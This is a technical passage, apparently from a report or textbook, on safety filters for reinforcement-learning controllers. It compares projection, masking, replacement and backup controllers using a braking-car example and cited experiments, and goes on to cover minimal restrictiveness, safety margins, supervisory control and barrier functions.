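A network can also learn the limit on the action without learning a value function. Barrier functions and reachability both end in a linear inequality on the action, and Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) train a network to produce that inequality in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*. In one version, they sample states from an already verified invariant set, try random actions for a short time, and label each action by whether the system stays in the set. The network learns a boundary between the safe and unsafe actions, typically with a higher training penalty for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one. In simulation, the resulting limiter came close to one based on the true dynamics. The other version needs no verified set but learns by trial and error, so failures have to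 occur during training, at least in simulation. In both versions, the safety theorem applies only if the boundary meets its conditions exactly, which training does not ensure.

Random testing can measure how often a learned set is wrong, but the result holds only for states like those sampled. A controller trained to maximize reward with the limiter in place does not visit states at random. If the set wrongly includes a region that offers a faster route, training may lead the controller into it.

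## What should happen to an action outside the safe set?

A machine needs a command at every step, so a limiter that rejects a proposed action must send another. Usually many safe actions are available, and the choice among them affects both how the machine moves and what the controller can learn. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into three families. Replacement substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the proposed one, projection substitutes the closest safe action, and masking removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses.

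The braking car shows the differences. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, its safe accelerations run from −6 to about −1.79 m/s², out of a full range of −6 to +3. Suppose the network proposes +3.

### Clamping and projection

A clamp with lower bound $l$ and upper bound $u$ replaces an action $a$ with $\min(\max(a,l),u)$. This takes only two comparisons, but if the bounds are fixed at the car's physical limits, the clamp would let an action of +3 through. Clamping can be safe if the limiter recalculates the bounds in every state, as the highway cage of Kuutti and colleagues does.

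Projection extends the idea to actions with several components. The limiter solves

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \tfrac12\|\hat a-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

where $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the executed one. A safe proposal is its own closest safe action, so it passes unchanged. For the car, the closest safe action to +3 is the end of the interval, −1.79.

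If an action has more than one component, the designer has to decide what "closest" means. For example, when an action combines steering in radians with braking in m/s², the relative weight of the two units determines whether the limiter corrects mainly by braking or by swerving. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume that the safe set is convex, so that the closest safe action is unique. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The safe set is not convex when a car could pass an obstacle on either side, because there are two separate ranges of safe steering angles. A proposal to drive straight at the obstacle may be equally close to both ranges, and a tiny change in the proposal can then send the car round the other side.

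The computation needed to solve the problem depends on the constraints. With the linear inequalities of a barrier function, the problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly. A predictive safety filter needs more computation because it has to optimise a whole plan.

### A closed form for one linear constraint

When only one linear constraint matters, the limiter needs no solver. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, considered systems such as data-centre cooling, in which a few measured quantities must stay below fixed limits. Let $c(s)$ be one of these quantities, for example a temperature, and $C$ its limit. They trained a small network $g(s)$ to estimate how strongly each component of the action affects the quantity one step later:

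$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

The closest action that satisfies $c(s')\le C$ under this model is

$$\tilde a=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a+c(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}$$

The numerator of the multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If it is negative, $\lambda$ is zero and the proposal passes. Otherwise, the formula subtracts $\lambda g$ from the action, because moving against $g$ lowers the quantity most for a given change in the action. This lowers the prediction by $\lambda g^\top g$, which is exactly the excess. A small increase in the limit $C$ reduces the objective, half the squared change to the action, by $\lambda$ times the increase.

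We can try the formula on the car by taking $v^2-12d$ as the quantity and zero as its limit. The model predicts no change when the action is zero, but a car that holds its speed for half a second gets closer to the obstacle, and the quantity rises from −116 to 52. If we start from 52 instead, with a sensitivity of 29.5, the proposal of +3 gives

$$\lambda=\frac{29.5\cdot 3+52}{29.5^2}\approx 0.1614,\qquad \tilde a\approx 3-0.1614\cdot 29.5\approx -1.76$$

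The exact limit is −1.79. The linear model leaves out the term $0.25a^2$, and this small error lets the car reach the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on. With a limit of −1 instead of zero, the formula gives −1.80, which is safe.

Dalal and colleagues also relied on such margins. A simulated ball had to stay inside a unit interval or cube, and a simulated spaceship had to avoid walls. The corrections began 0.1 from the ball's boundaries and 0.05 from the spaceship's walls, in a corridor of width one. They trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained a DDPG controller whose actions were corrected by the formula. They recorded no violations in ten runs on each of the four tasks. DDPG with a penalty for approaching the walls kept violating the limits at all six penalty distances they tried.

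These test results do not amount to a proof, because the limiter depends on a learned model. A model that predicted held-out data more accurately did not always make a better limiter. Repeating one random action throughout each training episode gave better predictions but worse protection than choosing a new action at every step.

The formula also assumes that at most one constraint is active. When two are active, it corrects only for the one with the larger multiplier, so avoiding one wall could push the machine into another. Corners, where two walls meet, caused no trouble in the experiments. If a few constraints can be active together, a program can try each combination of active constraints or use a general solver.

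### Replacement by a random or backup action

Replacement can use any safe action, not just the closest one. One version draws a random action from the safe set. For the car, the draw falls between −6 and −1.79 and averages −3.9. Another version uses the backup controller's action, −6.

Some methods keep the executed action closer to the proposed one without solving an optimisation problem. Krasowski and colleagues describe a shield by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the controller ranks several actions and the limiter executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of the ranked actions is safe. In a method by Shao and colleagues, the limiter samples random actions around the proposed one and executes the closest safe one, or a backup action if it finds none.

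The next table compares the responses for an unsafe and a safe proposal. The last column shows what the car can still do half a second after the unsafe one.

| Response | Executed for +3 | Executed for −3 | Highest safe acceleration one step after +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −1.79 | −3 | −6 |
| Random safe action (average draw) | −3.9 | −3 | −3.65 |
| Backup controller | −6 | −3 | −1.30 |
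| Masking by linear rescaling | −1.79 | −4.60 | −6 |

Projection changes the first action least but leaves only full braking for the next step, because it puts the car exactly on the edge of the safe set. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection also left very few safe actions after a few unsafe proposals in a row. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the set. The backup controller changes the first action by 9 m/s², compared with 4.79 m/s² for projection, but leaves the network more choice afterwards. Fisac and colleagues, whose work Krasowski and colleagues review, argue that moving as far as possible from danger performs better than projection when the model of the real environment is uncertain.

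### Switching for longer than one step

A limiter can also keep the backup controller running for a while. Dalal and colleagues describe this arrangement in critical industrial systems, where a conservative heuristic takes over in borderline situations and runs until the system is far from its limits. This avoids rapid switching between the two controllers, but the limiter discards the network's proposals in the meantime, including the safe ones.

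Suppose the car returns control to the network only when every acceleration up to +3 is safe again. Full braking keeps the distance to spare at 9.7 metres, but a slower car covers less ground before its next decision, so the car meets this condition at about 12 m/s. The backup controller brakes for six steps, or three seconds, and returns control at 10 m/s, 18 metres from the obstacle. If the limiter had replaced the network's action for only one step, the network could have resumed control at 25 m/s. A proposal of −3 would have been safe at that point, but the switching limiter executes −6.

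The backup controller can itself be learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovery policies, which learn to intervene when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. They are useful when recognising danger is easier than finding the best way to do the task. A designer who needs a guarantee still has to prove that the recovery policy works.

### Masking discrete actions

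Masking is simplest when the controller chooses from a short list. The limiter checks every action on the list, sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero, and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(b|s)}\quad\text{for safe } a$$

Suppose the car's network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the actions −6, −3, 0 and +3. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, only −6 and −3 are safe, so their probabilities become one third and two thirds, and −3 remains twice as likely as −6. If the controller instead picks the action with the highest predicted value, it compares only the safe actions.

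A short list of actions can force the controller to act more strongly than safety requires. The gentlest safe action on this list is −3, although −1.79 would be enough. Krasowski and colleagues mention Wang's study of automated driving, in which a controller with discrete masking reached the goal less often than one with continuous projection, possibly because the masked controller had only three actions to choose from.

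### Masking continuous actions

With continuous actions there is no list to check. Krasowski and colleagues proposed mapping the whole action range onto the safe range. If $\mathcal A$ runs from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ and the safe range from $l$ to $u$, the machine executes

$$\tilde a=l+(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{u-l}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

For the car, this shrinks the range from 9 m/s² to 4.21. The proposal of +3 becomes −1.79, as with projection. But −3, which was already safe, becomes $-6+3\cdot 4.21/9$, or about −4.60.

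Projection and replacement change only unsafe proposals, while rescaling changes almost every proposal, including safe ones. In this state, the network has to output about +0.41 to brake at 3 m/s², but on an open road the same output makes the car speed up. A network trained with rescaling can learn to account for this, because each output still leads to a different action. But if someone adds rescaling to a network that has already learned to copy a human driver, the car will brake harder than the driver would, even where the driver's choice was safe.

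The formula distorts actions less when its conditions are met. Krasowski and colleagues require both ranges to have the same centre, so that the middle action stays the same. The car's ranges don't meet this condition, because their centres are −1.5 and about −3.9, and the formula leaves only a proposal of −6 unchanged. When an action has several components, both sets must also be boxes with sides parallel to the axes. This excludes some safe actions when, for example, the limit on one rotor's thrust depends on another's.

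Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended continuous masking to other convex sets. They give three methods:

- The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposal and shortens the distance along it, in proportion to how far the safe set and the full range extend in that direction. For our car, +3 becomes −1.79 and −3 becomes −3.62. Braking harder than about 3.9 m/s² passes unchanged.
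- The generator mask works with a zonotope, a set of the form $c+G\beta$ with every component of $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The network outputs $\beta$ and the mask calculates the action. This takes one matrix multiplication, but the network's outputs no longer have an obvious physical meaning.
- The distributional mask cuts off the unsafe part of the policy's probability distribution and rescales the rest, as in the discrete case. Safe actions keep their relative probabilities, but drawing samples from the result is slow.

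### Comparing the responses in training

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and rescaling on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The learning algorithms were TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), SAC (an off-policy method with a stochastic policy), DQN (which learns values for a list of actions), and continuous and discrete versions of PPO (an on-policy method). They trained each combination ten times and used the same safe set of states for all methods.

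All the limiters prevented violations in both tasks, but the differences between them were clearer in the quadrotor task. The table below gives the trained controllers' average return for four algorithms, where higher is better. The percentages show how often the limiter changed the action. The study's figure for masking is not comparable because it measures the size of the safe set.

| Algorithm | Random safe action | Projection | Masking |
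|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

With SAC, random replacement reached −0.15 and projection −0.20. Their intervention rates differed much more, at 5 per cent for replacement and 52 per cent for projection. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average and advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter.

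The average hides variation between algorithms. Projection beat random replacement with continuous PPO, and masking came first with TD3. Some of the differences are also small compared with the spread between results; random replacement with discrete PPO had a standard deviation of 0.16. The backup controller did worse than a random safe action with discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC, but better with continuous PPO (−0.27). The same survey reports that backup actions also outperformed random ones in a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues. Apparently, a backup action suited to the task can help more than the variety that random actions provide.

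A limiter did not always improve the return either. Discrete PPO without a limiter had a return of −0.11, slightly better than all three methods in the table, and committed no violations once trained. Continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC without a limiter had returns between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent.

Projection may have ranked low partly because of how the controllers learned. It gives our car the same acceleration for every proposal from −1.79 to +3, so the controller can't learn which proposal was better. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The quadrotor figures above come from training without a correction for it. In the benchmark, projection got its best average return when unsafe proposals were penalized. Markgraf and colleagues also found that countermeasures improve projection, but they compared only versions of projection, so their results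 do not show whether it would beat replacement with these countermeasures.

### Later results on continuous masks

The newer masks change the ranking. Stolz and colleagues compared them with random replacement on four simulated tasks, using PPO and ten runs for each method. In the first task, Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two others involve stabilising a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. The fourth, Walker2D, has a two-legged walker with a cap on the combined effort of its joints to represent a battery limit.

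| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

The masks were clearly better than replacement on Seeker and Walker2D and about equal to it on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the safe set is not too small a part of the action range. The safe set averaged 70 per cent of the range on Seeker and 25 to 28 per cent on the quadrotors. Walker2D is an exception, because its safe set was only about 8 per cent of the range but masking had its largest advantage there. This is probably because random replacement discards the network's choice on most steps in Walker2D, while a mask still lets the network control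 every joint. Walker2D is also a weaker test of a safety limiter because its safe set is the same in every state.

On Walker2D, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 2.5 times for replacement. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower, so the study left it out of the comparison. The study also did not test projection or a backup controller, so no single ranking covers all the methods. The evidence for the newer masks comes from one algorithm.

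### Choosing for an action space and a computing budget

Masking is easy to implement when the list of actions is short, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the list's length. If the number of states is also finite, the designer can work out the safe actions in advance. The list grows quickly when an action has several components. Ten levels each for steering and braking make 100 combinations to check, and ten levels for each of six robot joints make a million.

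*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives projection as the typical choice for continuous actions. Projection suits a designer who already has linear constraints, because a quadratic program can find the action in time. When only one constraint matters, the formula of Dalal and colleagues can do the same. Projection can work from the constraints alone, whereas the ray mask needs the centre of the safe set and its boundary in any direction. The generator mask takes little computation once the set is available as a zonotope, but computing a new set in every state can take longer than applying the mask. Neither mask works directly on a set made of separate pieces, such as the steering angles that pass an obstacle on the left or right.

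A backup controller requires the least computation. The limiter only has to check one proposal and have one safe action ready, however many actions the machine can take. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the safe set while the machine is running. It is also useful alongside projection, because small numerical errors can leave the solver without a solution when the machine is at the edge of the safe set. The limiter can then use the backup controller or, in a predictive filter, the last valid plan.

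## When is a limit minimally restrictive, and what does it cost?

TR 5469 asks for limits that are "minimally restrictive" on safe behaviour but gives no test for this. Oh and colleagues supply one. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the limiter executes when the controller proposes $a$. The limiter is perfect, or least restrictive, if in every state of the largest invariant safe set $\Omega^*$

$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

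The first condition makes the limiter safe, and the second stops it from changing safe proposals. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, a perfect limiter for the braking car leaves every proposed acceleration from −6 to −1.79 m/s² unchanged and replaces any higher one. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection to −1.79 and full braking at −6 both qualify. Masking by linear rescaling does not qualify, because it changes the safe proposal −3 to −4.60.

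Oh and colleagues prove that outside $\Omega^*$ every policy has some chance of eventual failure. A limiter that permits actions outside $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}$ therefore cannot guarantee safety.

Many papers write the least restrictive limiter as a switch on the value function $V$ from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), the original controller acts while $V$ is positive, and the safest available action takes over when $V$ reaches zero. This works if the limiter can react at every instant. Our car holds each action for half a second, and at 28 m/s $V$ is still 9.7, so the switch would allow a proposed acceleration of +3 m/s². Half a second later the car would have 60.6 metres left and need 72.5 to stop. For controllers that act in steps, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues,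 2026) gives a version that checks $V$ at the next state instead.

A limiter that searches for a safe plan can also intervene needlessly, simply because it failed to find a plan that exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) puts a bound on this for a limiter that tries $N$ random action sequences. If

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\Big)$$

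and the limiter intervenes, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ its sampler had at most a chance $\epsilon$ of producing a safe sequence. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$, this takes 1,582 samples. The bound depends on the sampler, though. If the only safe manoeuvre is one that the sampler hardly ever generates, the limiter can satisfy the bound and still block a safe action.

### Set size, frequency and size of corrections

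Engineers use at least three measures of how restrictive a limiter is, and the measures can disagree.

The definition above concerns the size of the permitted set, so two limiters are easy to compare when one's set contains the other's. Kim and colleagues proved, for example, that gatekeeper leaves the controller alone wherever model predictive shielding does. Often neither set contains the other. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) introduces a safe set that covers regions an older construction misses but does not, in general, contain the older set. Switching from one to the other could free the controller in some states and restrict it in others.

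Another measure is how often the limiter intervenes. In *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), "minimal interference" means that a shield should use its backup policy as little as possible. The intervention rate depends on the controller as much as on the limiter. The same limiter may override a reckless network at every step and never override one that brakes early. In the quadrotor benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, all the limiters used the same safe set of states, but with discrete PPO, random replacement intervened on 2 per cent of steps and projection on 46 per cent.

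The remaining measure is how far the limiter moves an action. Projection moves the car's proposal of +3 m/s² by 4.79 m/s², and the backup controller moves it by 9 m/s², although both limiters have the same permitted set and intervene once.

TR 5469 calls for limits that are minimally restrictive on *safe* behaviour, which fits the first measure best. A low intervention rate is poor evidence that a limiter meets this requirement, because the controller may have learned to stay well away from limits that are far too tight.

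### Why the closest safe action can cost more later

Projection makes the smallest possible correction at each step, but the sum of these corrections may not be the smallest possible. Suppose the network in our car, at 75 metres and 28 m/s, keeps proposing to hold its speed. Projection brakes at 1.79 m/s² for half a second, which puts the car on the edge of the safe set, and then has to brake fully for four and a half seconds. Steady braking at 5.23 m/s² from the start would also stop the car in time. Its first correction would be almost three times as large, but the squared correction, summed over the whole stop, would be 11 per cent smaller.

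If the network were to brake fully on its own after the first half second, projection would be much better than steady braking, because it would make one small correction instead of changing every action. The limiter can therefore find the sequence of corrections that changes the controller's actions least only if it can predict what the controller will propose next.

A limiter that checks only one step ahead can also make the machine oscillate, which engineers call chattering. The controller drives the machine towards a limit, the limiter pushes it back, the controller's next proposal is safe again, and the machine returns to the limit. According to Wang and colleagues, a limiter that switches to the safest available action can cause chattering when the controller keeps driving the machine towards the edge of the safe set. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability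 Analysis* (2023) describes a smoother version, which executes the safe action closest to the controller's proposal once the machine reaches the edge.

The closest safe action reduces the jolts but does not always stop the oscillation. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, found strong chattering with a predictive filter that minimises the next correction, even when its model was very accurate. They changed the objective to cover the next $M$ corrections:

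$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w(j)\,\big\|\pi(s_j)-a_j\big\|^2$$

The weights $w(j)$ reduce the influence of later steps. The filter predicts the proposals $\pi(s_j)$ by simulating the controller on its model of the machine.

The test used a small Crazyflie drone. Its controller followed a path swinging 1.5 metres to either side, but the limits allowed only 0.75 metres to either side and a speed of 0.5 m/s. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps. The corrections are in metres because each command was a target position. Their total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

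| Filter | Steps changed | Total correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.26 |
| Two steps | 81 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 23.21 |
| Five steps | 175 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 13.69 |
| Ten steps | 194 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.18 |
| One step, with a penalty on changing commands | 299 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 15.86 |

The ten-step filter intervened about two and a half times as often as the one-step filter, but its total correction was 31 per cent smaller. It also reduced the drone's oscillation near the limits from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Choosing a filter by intervention rate alone would therefore have favoured the one that shook the drone most.

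The ten-step filter is not least restrictive by Oh and colleagues' definition, because it may change a safe proposal to avoid a larger correction later. Doing so can improve safety as well as comfort. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that rapid changes in the commands can make the real machine depart from the model on which the guarantee rests. The filter needs more computation, about 60 per cent more per step in their cart-and-pole simulations. It must also run the controller inside its own simulation, so this form of prediction can't be used when a person is steering.

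The penalty on changing commands, used earlier in miniature car racing, also smoothed the motion. In simulation, however, it altered a fast movement that was far from the limits, while the one-step and multi-step filters left it unchanged.

### The best return behind a perfect limiter

Oh and colleagues prove that a controller with a perfect limiter can still achieve the same return as the best safe policy, even though the limiter takes choices away. They compare two problems. In the safety-critical problem, the controller has to maximise its return while staying out of the failure set with probability 1. In the filtered problem, it may propose any action, and the limiter counts as part of the environment, so the reward and the next state depend on the executed action.

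The proof shows that the two problems have the same best value:

1. In the safety-critical problem, the controller may choose only safe actions, so the best achievable value satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big\}$$

2. In the filtered problem, the controller may choose any proposal, but the limiter decides what the machine executes:

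$$V_\phi^*(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_\phi^*(s')\big]\Big\}$$

3. Every proposal leads to a safe action, and the controller can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, and the two equations are really one.
4. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so $V_\phi^*=V^*$.
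5. A trained controller and its limiter together form a safe policy, which earns the same return in both problems. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return, the pair comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

The argument in step 3 holds whenever the proposals, once limited, cover all the safe actions and no others. Linear rescaling meets this condition for our car, so it would also leave the best return unchanged, even though it alters safe proposals.

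The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The limiter uses the largest invariant safe set exactly, and does not change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the machine's dynamics change over time.
- The same limiter remains in place at deployment.

Oh and colleagues also show that algorithms proven to converge on ordinary problems also converge on the filtered problem, provided that conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold there. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, and action aliasing can still slow learning. A neural network may also settle on a poor policy with a perfect limiter, as it may without one.

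The same proof works for a smaller invariant set, except that the controller can then reach only the best return available inside that set. An overcautious limiter therefore reduces the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the best return in $\Omega^*$, and training cannot recover this loss.

### Training behind approximate limiters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. Its observations had 72 components in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a reachability grid.

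They therefore trained a fallback policy and a safety value function by reinforcement learning, and built two limiters from them. A value-based limiter used the learned value to judge whether the proposed action was safe. A rollout-based limiter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot came almost to a stop without a violation. Oh and colleagues trained the task controllers with SAC. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a limiter, ending the episode after any violation, and CPO, an algorithm that restricts expected violations. They ran each method five times, with 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

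The rollout-based limiter prevented every violation in both tasks. The value-based limiter allowed some, but fewer than either method without a limiter. On Goal, both limited controllers ended with about the same return as plain SAC, and CPO matched them only when it trained for longer. On Circle, the controller with the rollout-based limiter trained faster and reached a higher return than plain SAC, probably because the limiter kept the robot from wasting time on collisions.

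These results show that a good approximate limiter need not hurt training, but they don't test the theorem directly, because neither limiter was perfect. The value-based one had errors, and the rollout-based one rejected any action after which its fallback policy could not stop the robot in time, even if another policy could have. Plain SAC is also not the best safe policy, so the limiters could have matched its return while still ruling out better safe policies. On Goal, the robot could often take the shortest route without going near an obstacle.

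The experiments favoured the limiters in two further ways. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, twenty times as many as the Goal controller was allowed, and the violation counts exclude any violations during that earlier training. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the value-based limiter and kept those with the best combination of return and violations, 0.4 on Goal and 0.1 on Circle.

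### What a safety margin costs

Designers often shrink the permitted set on purpose because they do not know exactly how the machine will behave. Suppose our car can brake at 6 m/s², but the designer assumes only 4 m/s² in case the road is wet. The condition for a safe state changes from $v^2\le 12d$ to $v^2\le 8d$, and the highest permitted speed at 75 metres falls from 30 to about 24.5 m/s.

The margin also restricts what the car may do below that speed. At 75 metres and 24 m/s, a perfect limiter for a dry road allows every acceleration up to +3 m/s². The cautious limiter requires braking of at least 2.97 m/s², even on a dry road. A network trained behind it will learn to drive more slowly, because the limiter prevents the car from getting through at a higher speed, whatever the network proposes.

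To quantify this, suppose fog hides every obstacle until it is 75 metres away, and the car brakes as soon as one appears. The next table shows how long ten kilometres takes at the highest permitted speed, and what happens if the road turns out to allow braking of only 4 m/s².

| Assumed braking (m/s²) | Highest speed (m/s) | Time for 10 km (s) | Impact speed if braking is really 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
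| 6 | 30.0 | 333 | 17.3 m/s |
| 5 | 27.4 | 365 | 12.2 m/s |
| 4 | 24.5 | 408 | stops at the obstacle |
| 3 | 21.2 | 471 | stops with 18.8 m to spare |

Assuming a braking deceleration of 4 instead of 6 m/s² makes every journey take 22 per cent longer, even on dry roads. Assuming 6 does no harm until an obstacle appears on a wet road, when the car hits it at 17.3 m/s. Designers accept large margins to avoid such collisions, but each uncertain quantity adds its own margin, so a set can end up much too small. Also taking five metres off the measured distance to allow for sensor errors lowers the highest speed further, to 23.7 m/s.

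The margin in the last row adds no safety if 4 m/s² really is the worst case. Better information can remove such unneeded margins. Oh and colleagues describe work in which Akametalu and colleagues treated the unknown part of a machine's dynamics as a disturbance, learned it from data with a Gaussian process, and relaxed the limits accordingly. With an estimate of the road's friction, the car's limiter could allow 30 m/s on dry roads and keep the limit at 24.5 m/s on wet ones, but it would then depend on that estimate being right.

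### Maximally permissive supervisors

In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control, which defines minimal restriction exactly for systems with a finite number of states. They studied discrete-event systems, such as production lines, which move from one state to another when an event occurs. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine finishing its job or breaking down. A supervisor is maximally permissive if it allows everything that any correct supervisor could allow.

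Suppose machine A puts parts into a buffer that holds only one, and machine B takes them out. The supervisor can stop A from starting but not from finishing, so it has to keep A from starting whenever the buffer is full, because A might finish before B removes the part. A supervisor that also kept A idle whenever B was working would be just as safe, but it would waste production time. The maximally permissive supervisor keeps A from starting only when the buffer is full.

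A maximally permissive supervisor exists for the same reason that a largest invariant set does. Two correct supervisors can be combined into one that allows any event either of them allows. The combination is safe as long as permissions depend on the current state and both supervisors can keep the system safe from that state. Combining all correct supervisors this way gives the most permissive one. This works for requirements that something must never happen. Requirements that something must eventually happen are harder, because a supervisor can always allow one more delay but cannot allow delays forever.

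Shields apply this idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two places to put one. A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions before the learner chooses, much as a supervisor disables events, while a post-posed shield replaces the chosen action if and only if it is unsafe. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) divides continuous states into cells and solves a game between the controller and its environment. The solution is the most permissive shield for the cells, but not necessarily for the real machine. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) extends maximal permissiveness to systems with random transitions.

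A supervisor can also restrict behaviour while still letting the controller reach the unrestricted optimum, which is a stronger result than matching the best safe policy. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers a robot that is likely to malfunction if it turns right twice in a row. If the supervisor forbids only the second of two consecutive right turns, the robot can still try a right turn in any state if it arrives by a suitable route, so it can learn the value of every action. If the supervisor instead allows right turns only after two moves up, the robot can never try one in the lower two rows of a four-by-four grid and may miss the best policy.

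Chen gives a condition that tells these cases apart before training, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. The approach suits rules about sequences of actions. It cannot help when an action leads to disaster regardless of how the robot reached its current state, because the supervisor must then forbid that action every time the robot is in that state.

### Are barrier-based sets too small?

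TR 5469 describes the safe sets from barrier methods as "typically conservative". Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. The reachability value function is the solution to one particular problem, and it gives the largest safe set. A barrier function only has to satisfy an inequality, so many functions qualify for the same machine, and most of them give smaller sets.

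A state belongs to $\Omega^*$ if some available action can keep the machine safe, whether or not the limiter ever uses that action to move further from the edge. The committee's explanation is that these methods do not actively steer the system back towards safer regions. That is true of some limiters, but it does not explain the size of the set.

Some common constructions restrict the controller too little. High-order barrier functions, which use the higher derivatives of the safety margin, generally don't account for limits on the actions the machine can take. Wang and colleagues built one for a simulated car on a small race track and compared it with an approximation of the largest safe set, computed on a grid of about 159 million points. The barrier-based set included many states from which the car could no longer avoid leaving the permitted region. Such a set gives the controller more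 freedom only by letting it enter these states.

Backup barrier functions respect the action limits, and a longer simulation horizon can enlarge their safe set. For our car, suppose the terminal set contains only stopped states and the backup controller brakes fully. With a horizon of one second, the highest safe speed at 75 metres is 6 m/s. It rises to 18 m/s with three seconds and to 30 m/s, the true limit, with five. On other machines, the gain depends on the backup controller. A longer horizon also takes more computation.

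A barrier function can describe the largest safe set. Wang and colleagues show that, for controllers acting in discrete steps, the reachability value function is a valid barrier function. They also describe limiters that use a learned version of it on machines without a known model. Conservatism is common in practice, but the barrier method does not require it. A learned value function has approximation errors, however, so the designer may have to add a margin again.

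Even with the largest set of safe states, a barrier-based limiter can reject safe actions, because it also restricts how quickly the machine may approach the edge of that set. For example, the rule that the car may lose at most half its margin in one step required braking of 3.85 m/s² where 1.79 m/s² was enough. The set of safe states stays the same, but the car has to brake earlier. This makes the approach to the edge smoother, and a designer can change one number to choose how much freedom to give up for that smoothness.

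## Why can a simple clamp leave a model doing what the limiter does?

A learned component could come to mimic its limiter, as TR 5469 warns, in three ways:

- **The limiter decides.** The limits leave so little room that the machine does the same thing whatever the network proposes.
- **The network pushes against the limit.** All proposals beyond the limit produce the same executed action and the same reward, so training does little to bring the network back inside, and sometimes drives it further out.
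- **The network copies the limiter.** Its training data include actions that came from the limiter, and it learns to reproduce them.

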